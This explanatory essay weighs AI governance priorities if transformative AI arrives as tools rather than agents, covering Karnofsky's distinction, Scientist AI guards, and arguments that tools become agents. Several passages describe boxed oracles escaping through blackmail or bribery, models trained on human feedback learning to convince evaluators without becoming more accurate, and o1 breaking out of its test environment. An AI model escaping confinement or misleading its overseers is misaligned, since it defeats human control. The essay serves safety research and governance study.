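# How governance priorities should change if the first transformative AI systems are tools rather than agents

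## What tool and agent mean, and how a policy can depend on the difference

A tool AI gives a person information, predictions or plans, and the person decides and acts. An agent AI, or agent, acts towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. A chatbot that explains how to fix a fault in a program works as a tool. A system that opens the program's files, rewrites the faulty part, tests it and sends the new version to customers works as an agent. Both systems may use the same AI model.

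AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices meant to limit the harm AI does while keeping its benefits. Most proposals rest on an assumption, sometimes unstated, about what powerful AI will look like. For example, a rule that operators must be able to shut a system down within a minute could matter a great deal if the system runs by itself for days and can move money. It matters much less if the system only answers questions, because anyone who dislikes an answer can ignore it.

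### One calculation, two endings

The modern distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to work out how to build a safe, or "Friendly", superhuman AI. One of his objections, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed, with little argument, that any such AI would be an agent.

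In Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both use a set of data, D, to calculate which action, A, would most increase a quantity, P, that somebody wants to maximise. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also do well.

A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had argued by email over a short program that captures the same idea. (Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, was defending the institute's work.) Stripped down, it runs like this:

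```
for each possible action A:
    outcome = predict(A, D)
    score   = P(outcome)
    if score is the best so far, remember A
report the remembered A
```

Changing "report" to "execute" in the last line of the program turns the tool into an agent. The rest of the program stays the same, so a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. Tallinn worried that somebody could easily make this change, and later critics raised the same concern.

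Karnofsky's everyday example of a tool was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings and look at another, or close the map. As Karnofsky put it to Tallinn, Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it. A self-driving car does much the same route calculation and then turns the wheel, brakes, and picks a detour when it meets a closed road. People can object to a bad route in either case, but with the map they can do so before the car moves.

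Karnofsky concluded from this that there is no reason to expect Google Maps to trick anyone, because it has no goal in the world that a false answer would serve. It can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary software error. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way and would be far safer than an equally capable agent. He applied the same reasoning to collecting new data, which might look like a kind of action. A tool treats its data as fixed, and where more data would help, it reports what to collect and why. Karnofsky did allow that people might drop some of their checks on data collection once it had a good record, so even the original proposal left room for a tool to become somewhat more like an agent over time.

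The definition depends on programmers being able to find the point where calculation stops and execution starts. That was a fair description of most software in 2012. But today's leading models learn from examples, and nobody writes out their reasoning as a loop with a last line to edit. People can still see and control what a model is connected to and what it is allowed to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, therefore describes agents by their behaviour, as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. It separates a system's access, such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account, from its permissions, such as the authority to run code or make payments. A model with neither is close to Karnofsky's tool, at least as seen from outside.

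### Tools and oracles

Before Karnofsky, writers on AI safety had a different question-answering machine in mind, one that is easy to confuse with his. The oracle they worried about is a goal-directed system that people keep in a "box", meaning that they let it affect the world only through its answers. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke model the oracle as an agent that gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and they assume that at least one of the answers open to it would eventually lead to its release. The oracle might escape through blackmail or bribery, or by giving an innocent-looking answer with effects that nobody traces until later. Armstrong and O'Rorke then look for ways to get useful answers from such a system anyway.

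Karnofsky's tool does not need to be confined, because it has no goal that escaping would serve. He also distinguished it from an oracle whose designers have carefully given it the goal of answering questions helpfully. He thought that goal would probably be as hard to specify as "Friendliness" itself. The terms have never been used consistently, though. In the 2011 emails Karnofsky called his tool a form of oracle, and several readers of the 2012 critique doubted that a general-purpose tool could be anything other than an oracle.

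A tool and an oracle look the same to a customer or an inspector because both take questions and return answers. This makes policy awkward, since the two need different oversight. If the system is a tool, the main thing to watch is what people do with the answers. If it is an oracle, somebody also has to find out why it gave those answers and not others, and a rule that only keeps the system from acting won't be enough for that.

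### What would make AI transformative

The tools and agents that matter for governance are those with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, usually called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Coefficient Giving's later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, stresses that this change is far more extreme than what people usually mean by a "transformative technology" or a "fourth industrial revolution".

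Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology, without their help, and that technology then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about what it would cost to employ people.
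- It is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

None of this requires an AI that can do everything a person can, and the science route doesn't obviously require an agent either. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Scientists could choose among its suggestions and run the experiments themselves, and discovery might still speed up enormously. The first description concerns what the AI *could* do unaided, and Karnofsky points out that people might stay involved anyway, perhaps making faster progress with the system than it would make alone. A society could therefore have transformative AI and still leave it to people to turn plans into action, though competition might prevent this.

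### Two routes to harm

A system that powerful could do great damage through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for extreme cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, but milder cases raise many of the same policy questions.

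If transformative AI comes first as a tool, misuse accounts for more of the danger. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool he had in mind would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He said he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a runaway program. A tool can supply the knowledge and planning needed to design weapons by answering questions, without taking any action itself. A similar concern already affects releases. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

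Criminals can misuse agents as they can misuse tools, but agents can also cause harm that nobody ordered. Agents also leave less time to correct a mistake, because they can do harm before anyone notices it. How much harm an agent can do depends on its access and permissions and on how critical the systems around it are. For example, an agent that can rent cloud servers has more ways to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does.

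A tool does not remove the second route altogether, because the protection depends on how well a person judges its answer before acting on it. Sometimes the answer is wrong, since AI systems invent facts, write flawed code and give misleading advice. An alert user can usually catch such errors, but this gets harder when the plan is long and technical. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a harmful plan from a superintelligent tool would not be labelled as harmful. It would read more like a list of tasks (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician), and the user would have to rely on the tool's own summary of where they lead. If engineers try to fix this by favouring the summaries that people approve of, they may get summaries that are good at winning approval, whether or not they are accurate.

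Armstrong's argument was about a hypothetical superintelligence, but researchers have seen a small version of the effect in the laboratory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems given feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The systems did nothing except answer, and nobody had asked them to deceive. This result weakens Karnofsky's inference from Google Maps, because training on human approval can reward misleading answers even when no programmer has given the system a motive to mislead. It doesn't show that tools will manipulate people on a large scale.

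Users may also stop checking what a system produces. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. If this spread through a society, it could lead to what they call "passive loss of control," in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes without any system seizing it. A minister who signs whatever the model recommends still formally makes the decision, and so complies with a law that requires only human approval.

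### How a measure can depend on the answer

The measures that governments and companies are considering fall into four families. Oversight keeps people able to check and stop a system, such as through a rule that an employee must approve any payment before an agent makes it. Liability rules determine who pays when things go wrong, including whether a developer owes compensation for a system's mistake even if the developer took every reasonable care. Controls on computing power apply to the chips and data centres that AI needs, and might require developers to tell the government before using more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Measures against misuse try to stop people who mean harm, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences.

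Any of these can fail because its drafters tied it to the wrong thing. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, calls this "governance misspecification". Lawmakers pick a term as a proxy for the danger they care about, and over time the term stops matching the danger. Its example is the American export controls of the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers got faster so quickly that officials changed the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The term "agent" could fail in the same way. A law that covers only agents does nothing about a tool that helps someone build a weapon, and a law that treats human approval as proof of safety may miss the minister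 who readily signs whatever an AI system recommends.

A robust measure is a policy worth having whether early transformative AI is a tool or an agent. Screening DNA orders looks like one, because the check works the same way whether a person places the order on a tool's advice or an agent places it. A robust measure can still be weak, since "robust" means only that it remains useful in both cases. The payment rule is different because, with a tool, a person makes the payment anyway, so a formal approval step adds little, though it does no harm.

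A reversing measure helps with either tools or agents and is useless or harmful with the other. Suppose a government allows only a handful of closely watched organisations to run the most capable systems. If those systems are agents that might escape control, having fewer operators probably reduces the chance of a disaster. If they are tools that reliably give their users what they ask for, the same policy gives a few people an extraordinary advantage and few rivals. Karnofsky thought the tool he described would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let others impose checks and balances, and this policy could remove some of those checks.

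Autonomy, the degree to which a system operates without human direction or approval, has many levels and depends on both the model and how people deploy it. Tools and agents can also coexist, as they do now, so if the first transformative AI is a tool, there may still be many agents that are less capable. In that world, which governance measures would keep their value, which would lose some of it, and which would start to do harm?

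## The case for keeping powerful AI a tool

Some researchers and campaigners think people can choose whether the first transformative AI systems are tools or agents, rather than just forecast it. They think AI could transform science and the economy without acting on its own, and that people would lose little by limiting it to that. In their view, governments should keep the most powerful systems as tools at least until somebody knows how to control agents.

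### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, argues for keeping powerful AI a tool in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Such systems could replace people and whole organisations, and nobody could be sure of controlling them. Aguirre wants society to close the "Gates" to these systems, partly by capping the computing power that goes into them.

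Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the properties. An auction bidding bot acts by itself but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman only at that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. A passive oracle that answers hard questions in any field is general and intelligent but doesn't act, while a self-driving car acts by itself and drives well but can do nothing else. Aguirre would allow such systems, though he expects them to need a lot of managing. He doesn't think tools are harmless, either. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can maul you but can't decide to do so, as a pet tiger might.

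Aguirre uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky did, since the bidding bot is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Aguirre cares about control, which for him has two parts. People should stay closely involved in what a system does and keep the important decisions for themselves. Where a system does act alone, its makers should offer a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The strongest reason to believe one would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote, programmers could prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hoped AI would help them do the same for much larger ones.

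Aguirre's other main claim is that tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. Many of the most capable systems are already narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. He argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because good tools would make the human ones faster. The same goes for medicine, though he concedes that some cures would come later this way and calls that a real drawback. But society can still build autonomous systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, while it may not be able to undo a disaster.

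This is a good argument for a fairly short wait, but it weakens as the delay grows, because people who die of a curable disease in the meantime don't get the benefits later. "Nearly everything" is Aguirre's judgement, with no estimate to support it. The claim seems most plausible where ideas are scarce, as in drug discovery, and least plausible where the work has to happen faster than a person can approve it.

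### An earlier version: AI as a set of services

Aguirre also suggests combining AI components with ordinary software. The combined system would be general and highly capable, but no single part would come close to being a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a version of this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He noted that AI development is itself a collection of tasks, such as designing a model, preparing data and testing the result. Engineers can automate these one at a time, so AI progress could speed up enormously without any single system improving itself.

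Drexler called the outcome "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job with limited time and resources. One translates a document, another designs a circuit, and a third looks for faults in the design. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so together they could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could do. No single service needs a lasting goal of its own, and people can use one to check another.

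Drexler offered this partly as a forecast, which has held up only in part. The leading companies trained general-purpose models and built agents on top of them instead of assembling thousands of specialized systems. Developers can still use the design by splitting a general model's work into small jobs and putting checks between them. But its safety depends on how people arrange the services, and anyone can rearrange them.

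### How a Scientist AI would work

General question-answering systems are the hardest case for this view because a machine that only answers questions might still have goals that its answers serve, a concern raised in the debate over oracles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has spent the last few years working on a way to build a question-answering system without such goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

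The design is based on an explanation of why current models flatter users and show apparent self-preservation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September 2026, Bengio hypothesises that both behaviours come from the two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, and can pick up those people's goals in the process. Developers then train them by trial and error, which reinforces whatever gets results or pleases the people rating the answers. If these hypotheses are right, such behaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

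A Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the *world model*, proposes theories that would explain the data. It doesn't pick a winner. It gives each theory T a probability in light of the data D, using Bayes' rule:

```
P(T | D)  is proportional to  P(D | T) × P(T)
```

The first term on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, falls exponentially with the theory's length, so it favours simple theories. If two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one is about a thousand times less likely.

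The second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that the answer is right. Ideally it averages over every theory, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

```
P(Y | X, D) = sum over all T of  P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)
```

Suppose two equally simple theories explain the evidence on a new drug equally well, but one puts the risk of serious harm at 1% and the other at 41%. The inference machine should output 21%. An ordinary neural network can do well in training by learning either theory, and if it learns the first, it will output 1% with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

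Nobody can compute that sum exactly, because there are too many theories. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate it, partly on examples that the world model generates. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. If the world works similarly, real data is needed only to learn the rules, and practice on generated examples can teach the network to apply them. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

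Bengio and colleagues explain why Scientist AI would not be an agent by describing three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness. They think dangerous agency needs all three. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only report probabilities and is meant to have no goals. Removing one pillar should be enough, but they target two in case one method fails.

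Several features of the design help keep goals out:

- The training data is fixed, so the system can't do better in training by changing the world.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it hard to pursue a plan.
- Each properly posed question has one correct probability, so there should be no room to choose among equally good answers for the sake of their effects.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This matters for something like an election forecast, which could otherwise help to make itself true.

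The newest version of the design adds a distinction between facts and things people say. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would relabel most of the training text as "communication acts", so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat". The system, now called the Predictor, has to explain why the author wrote it. One possible explanation is that the Earth is flat, and another is that the author is mistaken. The researchers would reserve plain factual statements for things like measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses that the Predictor has to judge. A user can then ask whether a claim is true rather than what a person would say about it.

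The other main requirement is "consequence-invariant" training. Developers may never reward a Predictor, or choose one version over another, because of what happened after people used its answers. This removes the feedback that, in the experiment described earlier, taught AI systems to be convincing without making them more accurate. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it never gets a training signal for preferring one effect to another.

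From these requirements Bengio, Richardson and colleagues derive a bound on the risk. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would cause some specified harm with more than a set probability, even with a safety filter in front of it. Then:

```
chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R
```

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were one hundred, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

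The argument for a small R is that serious, deliberate harm would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger many separate times, and random errors almost never all point the same way. C should also be small, since training doesn't directly reward such a pattern. This improves on Karnofsky's inference from Google Maps because it makes the required conditions explicit. But both numbers rest on argument, and C is easier to doubt. Training might reward some feature that happens to correlate with dangerous behaviour, and the theorem works only if that effect stays limited. The bound is also relative to the evidence in the data, so even an honest Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contains no evidence of it.

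### Using a predictor to check agents

The Predictor could also make agents safer. Before an agent acts, ordinary software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the proposed action is to cause various harms, and block it if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor forecasts what the patch might do, and that forecast informs independent verification and operational controls but doesn't replace them.

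A company that insists on running agents can still use a non-agentic AI to guard them, because stopping a bad action only requires predicting that it would be harmful. But Bengio et al. (2025) say the guard must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors, since a more capable agent could find actions whose dangers the guard fails to predict.

### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) puts its launch funding at $40 million, all from philanthropy. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the Predictor's only aim is to model the world accurately and neutrally, unlike an assistant that developers train to please. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, also at LawZero, have written a non-technical overview of the design.

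The theory has advanced a good deal, but the engineering is at an earlier stage. Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had become more optimistic because about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into precise conditions. The 2026 paper lists what the step that sorts facts from communication acts must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero is running two sets of experiments, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026). In one, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, it adjusts existing open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) to make them more honest. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guard for other companies' AI.

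Bengio has also changed his plan, and now intends to build an agent out of the Predictor by asking it questions such as how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while staying safe. This would address the obvious, long-standing practical complaint that customers want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. He believes similar guarantees will hold for the agent, though the 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor. If he is right, the best reason to favour Scientist AI is how developers train it, and a law that banned all agents would ban his safer one too.

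### A tool future to 2035

Neither Aguirre nor Bengio describes in much detail what a society built on tool AI would be like. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, tried to give a fuller description in 2025 with its Tool AI pathway, a scenario running to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre. In the scenario, people scale up powerful assistive systems with limited agency, which deliver many of the benefits usually associated with more autonomous AI.

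The scenario also assumes policies to deal with the economic effects, because tools could still take over a lot of paid work. One is a system of national and regional "capital dividend funds", which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. People could then have an income and some influence even if their labour was worth less. Aguirre similarly proposes a sovereign wealth fund that would invest some of the tax on AI companies in the companies themselves.

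Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a tool future, at least in the near term. This probably overstates support among experts, since people who agree to help with a project on tool AI are likely to favor the idea more than most. One reader replied that in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 votes went to banning agents. A member of the Foresight team answered that the experts mostly saw tools as an interim solution, which would give society time to prepare and leave the option of building more autonomous AI later. The two results may not conflict, because a permanent ban is a different proposal. The interim version is also easier to defend, because it relies only on Aguirre's argument about waiting and doesn't require tools to match agents forever.

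### Whether it would arrive in time

Critics of Scientist AI say the frontier is moving so fast, and costs so much to match, that the design may arrive too late to matter. Bengio's first reply is that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success, and that it would be foolish to spend all the money on patching current systems. This is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it gives governments no basis for judging whether they can count on the result.

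His more practical reply is that most of the existing technology can be reused, including large neural networks and much of the same data. LawZero can also do something useful before it finishes the full design, by adapting an existing model into a guard in the short term and training a proper Scientist AI from scratch later. But 80,000 Hours notes that adapting an existing model loses the mathematical guarantees. Training a frontier-sized model from scratch would cost billions, and 80,000 Hours put LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million. Unless a government or a large company pays for that training, the version that could be ready soon is the adapted model, which there is less reason to trust.

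Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem because it needs no new kind of AI, but it has its own timing problem. He wrote that most AI systems at the time closely involved humans. Agents have since become ordinary products, so keeping powerful AI a tool now means restricting what companies already sell and people already use.

### Honest answers to dangerous questions

A predictor with no goals of its own will still help a user who intends harm. The 2025 paper by Bengio and his colleagues lists designing biological weapons and tailoring propaganda among the possible misuses, and the guarantees in their 2026 paper do not cover misuse. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent with a simple loop of asking it what an agent would do next, taking that action, and feeding in the result.

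A subtler problem arises even when the user means well. Asking for the plan most likely to achieve a goal makes the system search for whatever works, which may include exploiting a loophole in the safety instructions. This could bring back much of the danger of an agent, even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

The proposed solution to both is to have a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer too likely to lead to harm. This could stop ordinary users, provided the company that runs the system keeps the check in place. It would not stop an operator who switches the check off or a thief who copies the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve this alone and call for laws and treaties as well. Aguirre would tightly restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can usually strip the safeguards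 from a model they can modify.

Bengio now thinks a catastrophe is probably more likely to come from people using AI to concentrate power than from accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. This complicates the case for keeping AI a tool, because as that risk falls, users and owners account for a larger share of the remaining danger.

### Rivals who build agents anyway

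The last objection is that restraint only helps if others join in. A country or company that sticks to tools may lose to one that builds agents, and because of this competitive pressure, many people doubt that powerful AI could ever be kept a tool.

Aguirre replies that a country that holds back gives up nothing worth having, because a system that nobody can control would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. A race between the United States and China would therefore decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". This reasoning holds if both sides believe the system would be uncontrollable. A leader who expects his own engineers to control it still has a reason to race, and so does one who suspects that the rival leader expects to control it. The argument also covers only the most extreme systems, and agents well short of that level can give their owners military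 and commercial advantages.

Bengio compares the competition between countries over AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners but all end up worse off, and concludes that they need an agreement. A safe design would help, since countries find it easier to give up dangerous systems if they can get most of the benefits without them. He would start with a coalition of mostly democratic countries that develop AI jointly, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. Middle powers such as Canada and Britain might join because they have little chance of winning a race alone. Countries that distrust each other would also need ways to verify compliance, so he wants more research on verification now. The offer seems attractive to countries that are behind in the race, but the United States and China have the most to give up by accepting it.

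### What governments would do first

Governments that accepted this view would prevent the dangerous combination before working on making individual systems safer. Aguirre proposes a firm limit on systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, with liability rules that get stricter as a system approaches all three. Bengio's most urgent request is that companies stop designing the next generation with AI systems they can't trust. A government that agreed with him could make this a legal requirement, which would constrain companies well before any system reached Aguirre's limit.

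Aguirre proposes a publicly funded "Apollo project" for AI that people can control, in place of a "Manhattan project" to build superintelligence. It would fund security features built into chips, methods for proving that an off switch works, a large effort to rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure, and scientific research that uses AI tools. Bengio also wants public funding for the verification research that treaties depend on, and LawZero hopes for government support to build Scientist AI at a useful scale.

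Some of these priorities don't depend on the first transformative systems being tools. Secure software is worth having whether the attacker is an agent or a person with a good tool. Proof that an off switch works matters much more for agents. The limit on autonomy is useful only if agents would otherwise come first, and it does nothing to stop people from misusing tools. Restricting the release of powerful models does address misuse, but it also leaves the most powerful tools with fewer owners, and Aguirre admits that safety and the spread of power conflict here. He suggests public or nonprofit development of AI, under democratic oversight, with assistants that have a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

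## The case that tools will be turned into agents

Even if governments wanted powerful AI to remain a tool, its owners could have good reasons to let it act. Letting it act would save time and money, and might also make it more intelligent. If those reasons are strong enough, the most powerful systems will be tools for only a short time, and laws written for that period will soon be out of date.

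*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the fullest version of this view. Gwern thinks agents will beat tools because they get more done and learn better.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic half of Gwern's argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

```
speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)
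```

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an AI and its human reviewer each spend an hour on a task, so f is 0.5. If a new model does its half ten times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast model could only speed it up by a factor of 1 / 0.5, or 2. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a reviewer who accounted for half the delay would be a crippling disadvantage.

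The incentive to remove the human reviewer grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose the AI and the reviewer each take an hour, so dropping the review cuts the task from two hours to one. If a faster model then does its part in six minutes and the review still takes an hour, dropping the review makes the task eleven times as fast. At that point an owner might accept a few more mistakes in exchange for the speed.

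The reviewer may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes were deciding more and more games, some as trivial as a misclick. People still contributed mainly by preparing openings.

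Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result and losing does little harm. Gwern's military example is less clear-cut. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. People remained in the loop, but their control was weakening, and there were signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly checking them.

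Developers have commercial reasons to push agents. Scientific American reported that they were promoting agents as the next wave of consumer technology, under pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments. But Gwern cites Drexler's 2019 report as a case for expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

However, Amdahl's law only covers how long one task takes. A company that wants more output and can tolerate some delay can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, or have them check only a sample of the output. The law matters most where each decision has to wait for the one before, as in trading, combat or defending a computer network during an attack.

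### How acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's argument about intelligence would apply even if nobody were in a hurry. A system that can choose which data to collect and what to try next can learn more than one that can't.

A simple case is finding the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". A learner that receives random examples needs roughly a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length. A learner that can choose its examples needs about ten, because it can ask about the middle, discard the half that can't contain the point, and repeat. In general, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. This is a toy problem, and real ones usually offer smaller gains.

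AlphaGo is a more realistic example. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern thinks any tool trained only on records of what experts do will also have situations missing from its training. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records don't show how to deal with those mistakes, and the tool may give terrible advice as soon as a situation stops being routine.

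Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to act as a tool and only answer, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it runs long enough for the gains from experimenting to make up for the losses. It also ranks systems only by how well they do the task. It doesn't show that an agent *will* hold back when it should, which matters to an owner worried about rare disasters.

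Much of what Gwern counts as action has little to do with governance. A neural network that chooses which part of an image to study, or a program that adjusts the settings of a training run, gains no power over the outside world. AlphaGo acted only inside a simulated game, and its owners could still have used the finished system to recommend moves to a person. The benefits of acting are therefore a strong reason to train models as agents, but a weaker reason to let them act after training. These benefits still count against Bengio's Scientist AI, which would give up some of them by learning from fixed data.

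### Plans that are hard to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that he doubted software normally works by giving advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without a person's approval, and factory robots move on their own rather than flashing lights to direct a worker. People notice the programs that consult them and so overestimate how common they are. Yudkowsky thought that human advice usually takes too much time or effort or adds too little, and that programs mostly rely on it for parts of the job that machines can't yet do.

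Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky had made the last line of his program, which reports the best action, sound much too easy. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommended moving a pawn, the full explanation would be a search through billions of possible move sequences. A future system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell by reading it whether the protein would fold as predicted. Asking the system to prefer plans that people understand gives it a goal about what people believe, which brings back the problem of specifying goals safely. He therefore expected a safe tool to need many of the same skills and insights as a safe agent.

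If he was right about explanations, human approval is worth less than Karnofsky assumed. A person who can't check a plan mostly adds delay, so an owner has little reason to keep paying for their approval.

Armstrong also argues, in *Tools want to become agents*, that the best plan for almost any goal could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most useful of them. The change need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could simply lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

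In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would do just that, as Google Maps does when asked for directions. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Another reader complained that nobody could assess how undefined designs would fail, which was a fair criticism of the more dramatic versions of the argument. But the basic argument doesn't assume that the tool has a hidden motive. If a small company asks a chatbot how to process its invoices more cheaply, it may well get the honest and sensible answer that it should use an agent.

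### Training for hard problems

Agents might also appear without anyone trying to build one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this will happen as companies train AI on harder problems. According to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, in the book's online supplement, curing Alzheimer's disease might take only some simple drug discoveries and good intuitions about molecules, but curing ageing seems to require a system that works out what it needs to know, runs experiments and keeps going when they fail. Training rewards whatever succeeds, so a system that learns to solve such problems will probably also learn to persist.

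*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. OpenAI had trained it to solve general puzzles but had given it no special training in hacking. The argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings or desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post responding to the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that people can reason about advanced AI *as though* it had wants.

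Drexler disagrees about where this leads. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he points out that evolution selected whole animals for survival, while developers select models for doing tasks well. Nothing in this directly rewards a model for keeping itself running. He would build on his earlier idea of limited services by having some systems draft plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry them out.

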